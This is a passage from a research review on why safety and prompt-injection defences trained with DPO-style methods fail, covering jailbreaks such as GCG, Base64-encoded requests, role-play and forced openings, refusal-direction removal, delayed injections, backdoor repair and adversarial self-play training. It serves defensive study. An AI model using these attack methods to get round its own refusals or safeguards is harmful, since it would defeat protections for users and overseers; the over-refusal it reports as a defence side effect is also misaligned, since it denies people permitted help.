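Even GCG succeeded more often in later tests than in the original SecAlign paper. In Meta-SecAlign's own tests, it succeeded 20.7% of the time against the 8B model and 47.1% against the 70B model. It succeeded 28.8% of the time against a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with SecAlign, but never against the Llama 3 version in the original paper. The models, prompt formats and attack settings differed, so it is hard to say which difference explains the higher success rates.

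### The developers' reply

The developers don't dispute the retest's results. In the 2026 version of the Meta-SecAlign paper, Chen and colleagues write that their model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks. Members of the group have since offered several explanations for the failure. One is that the attacks used in training were weak, and two others concern preference training itself.

One is that DPO uses the wrong reference model. DPO discourages the trained model from straying far from the undefended one, even on prompts with injections, where the undefended model behaves badly. In *SecPO*, Chen and colleagues therefore show the reference model the prompt without the injection. If $x_{\mathrm{inj}}$ is the prompt with the injection and $x_{\mathrm{clean}}$ the same prompt without it, the reward margin becomes

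$$m=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_{\mathrm{inj}})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x_{\mathrm{clean}})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x_{\mathrm{inj}})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x_{\mathrm{clean}})}$$

E-DPO, the safety variant that adds an ethical request to the reference model's prompt, works in much the same way. Each pair's gradient keeps the same direction, but pairs in which the injection strongly affects the undefended model get more weight. If an injection multiplies the odds of the bad answer by $e^{50}$ and $\beta=0.1$, the margin starts at −5 instead of 0, and the pair's weight starts at 0.993 instead of 0.5.

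This explanation has some direct support. The researchers trained two versions of each model on the same set of stronger attacks, one with DPO's loss and one with SecPO's. On SEP, the search attack's success rate against Llama-3.1-8B was 29.2% with DPO and 12.3% with SecPO. Against Qwen3.6-27B, it was 60.9% with DPO and 13.3% with SecPO.

Another explanation, from *SecOPD*, is that DPO judges each answer as a whole. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks about biodiversity and the data contain an instruction to append an unrelated sentence. A model with Meta-SecAlign's training answered the question properly and then appended the sentence. DPO's pairs contain no such mixed answers. The success rule in the original SecAlign test would also have missed this failure, because the reply began correctly.

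SecOPD has the model answer the prompt with the injection, and the undefended model then scores every token $z_t$ of the answer as if the injection weren't there:

$$A_t=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z_t\mid x_{\mathrm{clean}},z_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(z_t\mid x_{\mathrm{inj}},z_{<t})$$

If the model being trained gives the first token of the appended sentence a probability of 60% and the undefended model gives it 0.1%, the token's advantage is −6.4, so training makes it less likely. Tokens in the proper part of the answer get advantages near zero. The reinforcement-learning attacker that SecOPD mostly withstood succeeded 61.2% of the time against a model trained with GRPO, which scores whole answers. But SecOPD's later failure against the search attack suggests that scoring individual tokens isn't enough.

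### Protection against simpler attacks

Meta-SecAlign still offers good protection against crude injections, and it adds no computation when the model is in use. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of about 1,000 simulated tool calls, it cut the static ASR of Llama-3.3-70B from 53.8% to 0.5%. The reduction varies with the model and benchmark. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, Meta-SecAlign's training cut the ASR of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 58.6% to 16.2% on ASB, another static benchmark.

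The training also seems to teach the model more than just to skip anything that looks like a command. Chen and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to reword 804 sentences that were themselves instructions. It reworded 19.8% of them correctly before the training and 78.9% after. When it failed, it often obeyed the sentence instead.

However, attacks can succeed without being adaptive. DTaP-Bench contains fixed but carefully written injections for realistic agent tasks. In the *SecPO* tests, these succeeded 50.8% of the time against undefended Qwen3.6-27B, 45.9% with Meta-SecAlign's training, and 7.6% against the newer SecPO model. Many of the attacks that still worked presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful cases, the model also completed the user's task, so a user who checked only whether it was done would not have noticed the attack.

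*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested delayed injections, which tell the model to act only after a later message from the user. Meta-SecAlign-70B resisted every immediate injection in 2,002 AgentDojo episodes, but 11.8% of the delayed ones succeeded. By the time they took effect, the injected instruction was part of the conversation history, and a harmless message from the trusted user triggered it. Meta-SecAlign's training examples contain only one turn, so the model was not trained to ignore injected instructions from earlier in a conversation.

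## Why does a trained refusal fail on unfamiliar prompts?

Meta-SecAlign is weak against delayed injections because its training data left out a kind of prompt that an attacker could use. Researchers have also proposed other explanations for why refusals fail. Training may make a bad behaviour rare but leave it easy to evoke, change little more than the first few words of an answer, or suppress a behaviour inside the network without removing it.

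### Coverage

PPO and DPO average their losses over the training prompts, while an attacker looks for the prompt on which the model does worst. This difference explains why failures are possible, but not which prompts cause them. Models do generalise beyond the training prompts to some extent. For example, the ban on "purple" carried over to French.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) suggests that refusals can fail because of mismatched generalisation. Pretraining uses far more varied text than safety training, so a model acquires abilities that safety training does not cover. If a prompt relies on one of these abilities, the model can understand the request and carry it out without refusing.

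Their main example is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. Large models learn to read it during pretraining, but safety training probably includes few harmful requests written in it. The researchers tested 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests and labelled the answers by hand. The table shows how often some of their attacks succeeded.

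| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 3% | 0% |
| Popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Encoded request, plain answer | 9% | 0% |
| Encoded request and answer | 34% | 38% |
| Best combination of techniques | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. Claude refused a harmless request framed as the same role play, yet every harmful request still succeeded in some other form. Wei and colleagues call the last row an adaptive attack, but it only counts the best of 28 fixed attacks, so it doesn't meet Nasr and colleagues' standard for one.

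The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe from encoded requests because it usually couldn't read them. GPT-4 could read them, so it was open to this new attack. GPT-4 was somewhat better at resisting the older role-play prompt, which worked on 75% of requests, compared with 97% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

As with Mistral-7B and the cipher in SORRY-Bench, an attack's low success rate may only mean that the model lacks an ability the attack depends on. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, tested small open models on the same benchmark's reworded requests. Before safety training, four base models complied with only 0.3% to 4.1% of the encoded requests, compared with 70% to 78% of the plain ones.

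Translated requests are a better test because the base models complied with 60% to 64% of them. After safety training with DPO, Llama-2-7B complied with 6.6% of the original requests and 26.4% of the translated ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 2.5% and 1.8%. The same method left a large gap in only one model, so the contents of the training data aren't enough to predict where a model will fail.

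More varied training prompts might not fix the other problem that Wei and colleagues describe, competing objectives. Developers train models to follow instructions as well as to refuse, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing means disobeying a harmless-looking instruction. One such attack tells the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. With GPT-4, it worked on seven of the 32 requests, compared with two when the required opening was a neutral greeting. This difference suggests that the wording of the opening matters, though the numbers are small.

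Attackers can also combine techniques. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together, because the combination is less like anything in the safety training.

### Residual probability

Even optimal preference training leaves some probability of a bad answer, so repeated sampling may eventually produce one. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove the stronger result that, under their assumptions, some prompt makes the rare behaviour the usual one.

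They give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good) and split the model's distribution over text into a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

$$P=w\,P_-+(1-w)\,P_+$$

The weight $w$ of the bad component may be tiny. After a prompt $s$, Bayes' rule gives the new odds of the bad component:

$$\frac{w_s}{1-w_s}=\frac{w}{1-w}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

A prompt made of text typical of the bad component therefore increases that component's weight. The theorem needs two main assumptions:

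- After every possible prompt, the bad component's expected score is at most $\gamma$, a negative number.
- In text drawn from the bad component, each new sentence has a log probability that is on average more than $d$ higher under $P_-$ than under $P_+$.

Then for any $\epsilon>0$, a prompt of about

$$n=\frac{1}{d}\Big(\log\frac1w+\log\frac1\epsilon+\log4\Big)$$

sentences can bring the whole model's expected score below $\gamma+\epsilon$.

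Suppose $d=5$, $\epsilon=0.1$, and the bad component has a weight of $e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion. The formula gives 4.7, so five sentences are enough. Making the component a million times rarer adds only 2.8 sentences. If the developer draws 1,000 answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the attacker needs another 1.4 sentences.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. They fine-tuned a copy of the model to behave badly and used the copy's text as prompts for the original. On statements about agreeableness, the original began behaving badly after about three sentences, roughly as their fitted formula predicted. A standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

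They also estimated that $d$ was five times larger in the chat model than in the pretrained one. They conjectured that preference training might therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier to evoke.

The theorem's most questionable assumption is that the bad component stays bad after every prompt. Any distribution can be split into two parts, but a nonzero probability of bad output doesn't guarantee that one of them stays bad. For example, a model that occasionally writes one harmful sentence, then always stops and apologises, has a small chance of bad output but no component that stays bad, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Training a model to recover from a bad start could in principle break the assumption.

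The experiment is also quite different from a real attack. The researchers needed the model's weights to make the badly behaved copy, and they measured attitudes in single sentences rather than long, accurate instructions for a crime. The theorem also does not explain attacks like GCG, whose suffixes look nothing like text from a badly behaved writer.

### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

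In 2024, Qi and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens. According to Hu and colleagues, a model that gets past a safe opening may quickly go on to unsafe content.

The DPO loss does not prevent training from changing only the start of an answer. The reward margin depends on the log probability of the whole answer, and a large change at the first token can supply all of it. Suppose a model starts to comply with a harmful request only 0.1% of the time, but once it has started, it finishes the harmful answer 90% of the time. The harmful answer then has a probability of 0.09%, which looks safe, but an attacker who can force the opening raises it to 90%.

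As a remedy, Qi and colleagues train on examples in which a refusal follows the beginning of a harmful answer, much like the refusal term in Zhao and colleagues' dual-objective method. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested this remedy on five models with six kinds of jailbreak. For three of the jailbreaks, including GCG, they reran the attack's search on each trained model. The last column shows how many of 50 harmless but alarming-sounding XSTest prompts the model answered.

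| Model | Average ASR, before and after | GCG, before and after | Harmless prompts answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 14.2%, 2.2% | 58.0%, 3.5% | 72%, 30% |
| Llama3-8B | 10.9%, 2.2% | 17.5%, 8.5% | 98%, 26% |
| Gemma2-2B | 40.9%, 2.6% | 59.5%, 8.0% | 98%, 40% |
| Gemma2-9B | 47.5%, 39.6% | 40.0%, 23.5% | 100%, 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5%, 9.0% | 46.0%, 43.0% | 94%, 98% |

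GCG searches for text that makes a model begin its reply by agreeing, so if shallow refusals were the only problem, the remedy should have worked particularly well against it. GCG became much less successful against Llama2-7B and Gemma2-2B, but those models also refused most of the harmless prompts, so part of the gain may be over-refusal. Qwen2.5-14B kept answering harmless prompts and remained almost as vulnerable to GCG as before. Shallow refusals probably explain some failures, but not all.

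### Suppression without removal

Another possibility is that the mechanisms that produce harmful output survive training, and an attacker only has to reactivate them. Researchers have studied this most closely in models trained with DPO to avoid toxic language.

Much of a language model consists of layers of neurons. In the notation of Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, one such layer adds

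$$\sum_i m_i\mathbf{v}_i$$

to the model's internal state. The vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ is what neuron $i$ contributes, and the activation $m_i$ determines how much of it. Some of these vectors point towards swear words and insults. In a case study, also from 2024, Lee and colleagues held that DPO reduces toxicity by lowering the activations of a few such neurons. On this view, the model bypasses the toxic neurons and keeps them.

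A lower activation shows that a neuron's contribution has changed, but not how much of DPO's overall effect that change caused. Yang and colleagues measured each change's effect by activation patching. They took the model from before DPO and set selected neurons to their average activations from after DPO, leaving the rest unchanged. The model then continued 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, and a classifier scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 1.

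To find toxic neurons, they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal states, which gave them a direction associated with toxicity. They then patched the 256 neurons whose vectors were closest to that direction.

| Model | Before DPO | Toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
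| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

In GPT-2 Medium, patching the toxic neurons lowered the score by 0.080, while DPO lowered it by 0.335, so these neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect. In Gemma-2-2B, they account for only 2.5%. Lee and colleagues' explanation therefore covers at most a small part of DPO's effect.

Most of DPO's effect on toxicity came from small changes across the whole network. After DPO, slightly more than half of all neurons moved the internal state away from toxicity, and the others moved it towards toxicity. Yang and colleagues sorted the helpful neurons into four groups, according to whether their vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before DPO. Patching all four groups lowered toxicity about as much as DPO did, and by more on two models. This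 isn't too surprising, because the patch copies only the helpful changes.

The neurons' vectors hardly changed during DPO (the cosine similarity before and after was 0.99). Yang and colleagues infer that DPO only thinly masks harmful abilities, so a small disturbance anywhere in the network might bring them back. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by attacking the models. They also studied offensive text completion, which may work differently from refusing a dangerous request.

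### Refusals that depend on one internal feature

Researchers can estimate a refusal direction by taking a model's average internal state on harmful requests that it refuses and subtracting its average on harmless requests. Coalson and Hong found that removing this direction from the internal states of four models raised the share of harmful requests the models answered from 1–2.5% to 60–92%.

A model that stops refusing when a single direction is removed can be called fail-open, like an electric lock that opens when the power fails. Other parts of the network also contribute to refusal, but they didn't keep the model safe once that direction was gone.

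An attacker who can only write prompts can still change a model's internal states indirectly. All six jailbreaks weakened the refusal direction, by up to 83%. This correlation doesn't show that the weakening made the jailbreaks succeed, but the researchers tested that in one case. An attack that scrambles the request and asks the model to restore it succeeded 82% of the time against Gemma2-9B, even with Qi and colleagues' remedy. Adding the refusal direction back during the attack reduced the success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%.

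One defence trains the model to refuse in several independent ways. Each of ten rounds finds a direction in the model's activations whose removal disables refusal, blocks it together with all the earlier ones, and fine-tunes the model to refuse anyway. A KL-divergence penalty keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. Across five models and six attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 28.4% to 1.6%, and the models still answered an average of 88.5% of harmless prompts.

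In Llama3-8B, blocking all ten directions then raised the attack success rate to only 1%. But the researchers searched the finished model for a new refusal direction and found one whose removal raised the rate to 17%, so the backups were incomplete.

The same model had an average ASR of 0.5% under the six jailbreaks, the lowest of all five models, but its ASR was between 83.5% and 87.5% when the attacker wrote the first 5 to 25 tokens of its answer. Making refusal robust to the loss of one feature did not make it robust to an opening written by the attacker, so these seem to be separate weaknesses, at least in Llama3-8B.

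### Refusals that don't depend on reasoning

Hu and colleagues suspect that models refuse by recognising surface signs of harm, without working out why a request is harmful. They switched off the attention heads that seemed most important for reasoning in the early layers of three models. (Attention heads are the parts of the network that carry information between tokens.)

| Model | Reasoning accuracy, before and after | Safe answers, before and after |
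|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.4%, 23.8% | 100.0%, 99.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 48.7%, 33.4% | 99.6%, 100.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.3%, 32.8% | 97.0%, 98.2% |

The experiment supports the claim that a model can handle openly harmful requests without these heads, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion that current safety training is superficial. The experiment didn't include disguised requests, for which reasoning might matter more. The safety score also counted any answer that a classifier judged safe, so a damaged model that produced nonsense would have scored well.

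Their remedy is to train models to write out why a request is harmful before answering, and then to apply a modified DPO. In about 15% of unsafe outputs, only the reasoning or only the final answer was unsafe, and ordinary DPO doesn't distinguish between the two parts. Alignment-Weighted DPO computes a separate loss for each:

$$\mathcal{L}=w_{\mathrm{r}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reasoning}}+w_{\mathrm{a}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{answer}}$$

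The weights add up to one and depend on how much the preferred and dispreferred outputs differ in harmfulness. If a judge model's harmfulness scores differ by 1 point for the reasoning and 3 points for the answer, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75.

On SORRY-Bench's reworded requests, which are static tests, the average compliance rate for Llama-2-7B was 9.1% after safety training with DPO and 3.4% with the new method. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 1.0% and 0.8%.

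However, the model stayed about as safe as before when researchers added text meant to make it skip its reasoning. The training may therefore have improved the model's refusals without making them depend on the written reasoning.

### Refusal-escape directions

Ideally, whether a model refuses would depend only on what a request means. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, study departures from this ideal. They treat the vectors that represent a prompt's tokens as quantities that can vary continuously. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the direction in which a small change to these vectors most quickly moves the model from refusing to answering. Part of $\mathbf{g}$ changes how harmful the model takes the request to be. Subtracting that part leaves the refusal-escape direction:

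$$\mathbf{r}=\mathbf{g}-\mathrm{proj}_{U}\,\mathbf{g}$$

Here $U$ contains the directions that affect the harmful meaning. If $\mathbf{g}=(3,4)$ and only the first coordinate affects the meaning, then $\mathbf{r}=(0,4)$. An attacker can move along the second coordinate to make an answer more likely without changing how the model represents the request's meaning.

They also prove that removing all escape directions can conflict with usefulness. Cancelling these directions requires the network's main layers to compute a particular function near harmful requests, but giving good answers may require a different function near harmless ones. The proof assumes that these functions are analytic, a strong form of smoothness. If two analytic functions agree on a small open region, they also agree on the whole connected region around it. So if the two tasks require different functions, no single set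 of weights can do both exactly.

This conclusion is conditional, because Chen and colleagues don't prove that the two functions differ in any real model. They also acknowledge that a defence may only need to make escape directions weak, rather than remove them entirely.

Experiments on five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters compared harmful prompts with successful jailbreaks. As the vectors were gradually moved from those of the harmful prompt to those of the jailbreak, escape directions accounted for nearly all of the shift from refusing to answering. But this result follows partly from the definitions, because the harmful meaning was derived from the original prompt alone, so any change at a newly added token automatically counts as preserving it. The experiments also didn't test whether suppressing the escape directions would make attacks fail, which would be the most informative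 test.

### Larger models, reasoning models and adaptive attacks

Most of these explanations are compatible. Poor coverage is about which prompts the training reaches, while shallow refusals and reliance on one feature are about what the training changes in the network. The findings about scattered neurons and a single direction are also compatible, because a direction in the internal state can be the sum of small contributions from thousands of neurons. The clearest conflict is between Lee and colleagues' account of a few toxic neurons and Yang and colleagues' patching results.

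The explanations differ more in what they predict for newer models.

| Explanation | Prediction for larger or reasoning models | Strongest relevant test |
|---|---|---|
| Poor coverage | New abilities create new gaps unless safety training keeps up | Adaptive attacks on the "purple" ban and on published defences |
| Residual probability | Making bad behaviour much rarer lengthens the attack only slightly | Prompts from a fine-tuned copy of one model |
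| Few-token refusals | Reasoning first helps if the model can still turn back after a bad start | Stock attacks rerun on each trained model |
| One internal feature | Size alone doesn't help, but independent backups do | Stock attacks rerun on each trained model, and a new search for the feature |
| No reasoning about harm | Reasoning about safety helps more than general reasoning | Fixed rewordings |
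| Escape directions | Some remain at any size if safety and usefulness conflict | Analysis of existing jailbreaks |

Only the coverage explanation has much support from adaptive attacks, and researchers used those attacks to test whether unfamiliar prompts can break a defence, not whether larger models have more gaps. The evidence on size is mixed. Wei and colleagues found a weakness in GPT-4 that GPT-3.5 Turbo lacked, but Kurakin and colleagues' adaptive injections succeeded less often against Gemini 4 Argon than against an older Gemini model. Those models also differ in their training, so neither comparison isolates the effect of size. In Coalson and Hong's tests without added defences, jailbreaks succeeded slightly more often against Gemma2-9B (47.5% on average) than against Gemma2-2B (40.9%).

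There is even less evidence for reasoning models. Two versions of Phi-4-Reasoning, which Microsoft trained for general problem-solving, did much worse on SORRY-Bench than the models that Hu and colleagues had trained to reason about harm. This fits their prediction, but the models also differed in how much safety training they had. Coalson and Hong excluded reasoning models and note that such models may represent refusal differently.

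None of the 2026 defences in this group has been tested against an attack designed around its mechanism. For Coalson and Hong's method, such an attack would search for prompts that weaken all the refusal directions at once. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, an earlier defence that also works on a model's internal states. That result is a reason to test Coalson and Hong's method this way before relying on the 1.6% figure.

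## Does training against a live attacker help?

A defence trained on old attacks can fail against new ones, so several teams have included an attacker in training. As the model changes, the attacker looks for new weaknesses, and the model trains on the attacks that exploit them. This has made small models much harder to break with standard attacks, but some also began to refuse harmless requests. It's also unclear whether the worst attacks have become impossible or only harder to find.

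### The min-max objective

Adversarial training tries to lower the loss on the most damaging version of each prompt:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in T(x)}\mathcal{L}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $y$ is the answer the developer wants, $\delta$ is a change to the prompt $x$, and $T(x)$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner step keeps the weights fixed and searches for the change that raises the loss most. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed prompt, and the two steps alternate.

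SecAlign and the second round of DPO on "purple" use attacks collected in advance, so $\delta$ stays the same while the weights change. A live attacker would switch to exploiting whatever weakness remained.

If the inner search always found the most harmful allowed change, a low training loss would mean that no allowed change could cause much harm on the training prompts. Real searches have a limited budget, so a low loss may mean only that this search has stopped finding harmful changes.

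### Why the search is expensive for text

Because tokens are discrete, GCG uses the gradient only to suggest replacements, then runs the model on hundreds of candidates to see which help.

R2D2, a method that Mazeika and colleagues introduced with HarmBench, trains a model on GCG suffixes. It saves some computation by updating the attacks only at intervals. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) reports that one attack still takes 2,570 passes through the network, and the whole training takes about 166 million.

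They avoid the search over tokens by attacking the embeddings, the vectors into which the network first converts the tokens. The attack adds a small vector to each embedding and improves all of these vectors together:

$$\delta\leftarrow\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $y_l$ is a harmful answer and $\alpha$ is the step size. A limit $\epsilon$ on the length of each added vector keeps the prompt close to the original. Ten steps take 20 passes, so one attack takes less than a hundredth of the compute of an attack in R2D2.

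Someone who can only type a prompt can't carry out this attack, because the altered vectors usually don't correspond to any token. Researchers hope that a model trained to withstand small shifts in its embeddings will also withstand real text that has a similar effect.

### Continuous attacks with a preference loss

Xhonneux and colleagues used these attacks in two methods. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) makes a safe answer more likely and a harmful one less likely while the prompt is under attack. It also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. Continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO) replaces all this with a preference loss based on IPO:

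$$\mathcal{L}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x+\delta)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x+\delta)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

With $\beta=0.25$, the loss is lowest at $h=2$, where the model's odds of giving the safe answer $y_w$ rather than the harmful one under attack are $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the reference model's odds on the clean prompt. The later SecPO also gives the reference model the clean prompt. The loss rises again above $h=2$, which discourages the model from drifting towards refusing everything.

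CAPO's full training took about 553,000 passes, roughly 1/300 as many as R2D2's. The table shows the results for Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. AutoDAN creates readable jailbreaks by mutating and recombining earlier ones. MT-Bench rates conversations on a scale up to 10.

| Training | GCG, ASR | AutoDAN, ASR | PAIR, ASR | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
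| Original model | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% | 8.14 |
| CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% | 7.39 |
| CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 7.53 |

On the smaller Gemma-2B, CAPO cut GCG's success rate from 70% to 17.5%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 5.76 to 4.58.

None of the three attacks closely resembles the training attack, so this is evidence of generalisation. Preference training without the perturbations changed GCG's success rate by only 2.5 percentage points, so the perturbations were responsible for the gain. Across versions of Gemma, resistance to continuous attacks also rose with resistance to GCG, with a correlation of 0.99, although the reported p-value implies that this was calculated from only about four versions.

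The tests used 40 harmful requests, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7% on similar requests under the same attack. Later tests of CAT were less favourable. *MixAT* (2025) trained Zephyr-7B on a shortened CAT schedule and tested it against several attacks. The most successful single attack worked on 47.5% of requests, and for 75% of requests at least one attack worked. Xhonneux and colleagues had reported a 10% success rate for PAIR on a CAT version of the same model. The shorter schedule and the larger set of attacks may each explain part of the difference.

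### Latent adversarial training with DPO

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the perturbations deeper in the network. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues combined it with DPO to remove backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger phrase sets off (*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, 2024). They took five models that other researchers had trained to answer harmfully after a trigger, and tried to repair them without using the triggers.

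The inner search perturbed the model's internal states at four layers to minimise the DPO loss with the harmless and harmful answers swapped, which pushed the model towards preferring the harmful one. The outer update then trained the model with the answers in the correct order while the perturbation was still in place.

A reward model scored the answers to prompts containing the real trigger, with higher scores for safer answers. For one model, the average score was −12.9 before the repair, −8.7 after ordinary DPO and 2.7 after DPO with LAT. Ordinary DPO left the average negative for all five models and strengthened the backdoor in one of them. Adding LAT lowered the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, by less than one percentage point.

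The triggers were new to the repaired models, so LAT can protect a model against some inputs outside its training data. But the evaluators already knew the trigger used in each test. Searching for other inputs that bring back the harmful behaviour would be a harder test.

Sheshadri and colleagues also used LAT against jailbreaks, combining it with supervised refusal training instead of DPO. GCG's success rate against Llama-3-8B was 19.7% before training, 3.9% after refusal training alone, and 0.9% when the training included attacks on the model's embeddings and internal states. The final model answered 99.8% of the harmless requests they tested, though a later test of LAT found severe over-refusal.

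### Training an attacker and a defender together

A developer can also train a language model to write the attacks. Once trained, this attacker produces readable attacks without a long search for each prompt. The developer trains the defender on these attacks and uses the defender's answers to train the attacker.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) have a single model play both attacker and defender in their method, Self-RedTeam, described in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. The model rewrites a request as an attack and then answers the rewritten version. A judge model labels the result. The attacker gains when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, and the defender loses the same amount.

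They prove that if this game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender's answer to every prompt is safe according to the reward model. The proof assumes that a plain refusal always earns a reward of 0:

1. The defender can guarantee itself at least 0 by refusing everything, so its expected reward at equilibrium is at least 0.
2. If some prompt gave the defender a negative reward, the attacker could switch to that prompt and do better.
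3. The game would then not be at equilibrium, so no such prompt exists.

The theorem describes an ideal game in which the attacker can choose any prompt, whereas the attacker that Liu and colleagues train only rewrites requests from a dataset. Their training also adds rewards for format and for keeping the meaning of the request, and they acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. The guarantee also depends on how the reward model scores safety, so it would not cover harmful answers that the reward model scores as safe.

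Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, use separate models for the attacker and defender and train both with DPO on newly generated answers. They argue against making the attacker's reward the opposite of the defender's, because the attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker has to make the defender answer a harmful request helpfully or refuse a harmless one. A judge compares two attempts at a time and rejects attacks that change the meaning of the request.

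*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGRPO, which trains an attacker model and a defender model with GRPO, switching between them every ten steps. It rewards the attacker for obtaining harmful answers and for writing coherent prompts that stay true to the goal. It rewards the defender for withholding harmful answers and for being helpful on harmless requests.

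*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives its attacker no examples of jailbreaks. The attacker's reward is the StrongREJECT score of the answer multiplied by a judge's score for how well the answer fulfils the original request. If those scores are 0.8 and 0.1, the reward is 0.08, so the attacker gains little from changing the subject. The defender trains with GRPO to refuse successful attacks, and then with supervised fine-tuning on good refusals and ordinary helpful answers.

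| Method | Attacker in training | Attacks in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | The same model as the defender | Fixed benchmarks, and new runs of PAIR, AutoDAN and X-Teaming |
| AdvGame | A separate model, trained at the same time | Fixed benchmarks, new runs of PAIR, TAP and GCG, and the training attacker |
| AdvGRPO | A separate model, trained beforehand and then in alternation | Fixed benchmarks |
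| CHASE | A separate model, trained in cycles | Five kinds of attack absent from the defender's training |

TAP is a relative of PAIR that explores several lines of attack in a tree, and X-Teaming plans attacks over several turns.

### Results against fresh attackers

Paulus and colleagues attacked three versions of Qwen2.5-7B on HarmBench. Their own attacker had ten attempts at each request, and the other attacks ran with their default settings.

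| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |

AdvGame's attacker wrote only readable text, and the defender became most resistant to that kind of attack. A test with the training attacker alone would have given an attack success rate of 11.3%, compared with 25.3% for GCG. GCG, PAIR and TAP are off-the-shelf algorithms, so an attack designed specifically for AdvGame might succeed more often than any of them.

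Liu and colleagues' own tests showed moderate gains for Self-RedTeam. On Qwen2.5-14B, PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, but X-Teaming's fell only from 76% to 66%. The training used single prompts, which may be why multi-turn attacks still worked so well.

CHASE lowered the average StrongREJECT score of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.479 to 0.272 across its five test attacks. The improvement was smaller against PAIR, which adapts to refusals, and on one of the two datasets the score fell only from 0.705 to 0.565. These reductions come from a single cycle, in which the defender trained on successful attacks collected beforehand, so they are weak evidence about training against a live attacker. By the third cycle, the average score had fallen by 76%.

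### Does a stronger attacker produce a stronger defender?

Some evidence suggests that it does. Paulus and colleagues compared defenders trained against a live attacker with defenders trained against one frozen after it had learned only to write prompts in the right format. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time after training with the live attacker and 16.6% with the frozen one. On HarmBench the rates were nearly the same, at 4.7% and 5.1%.

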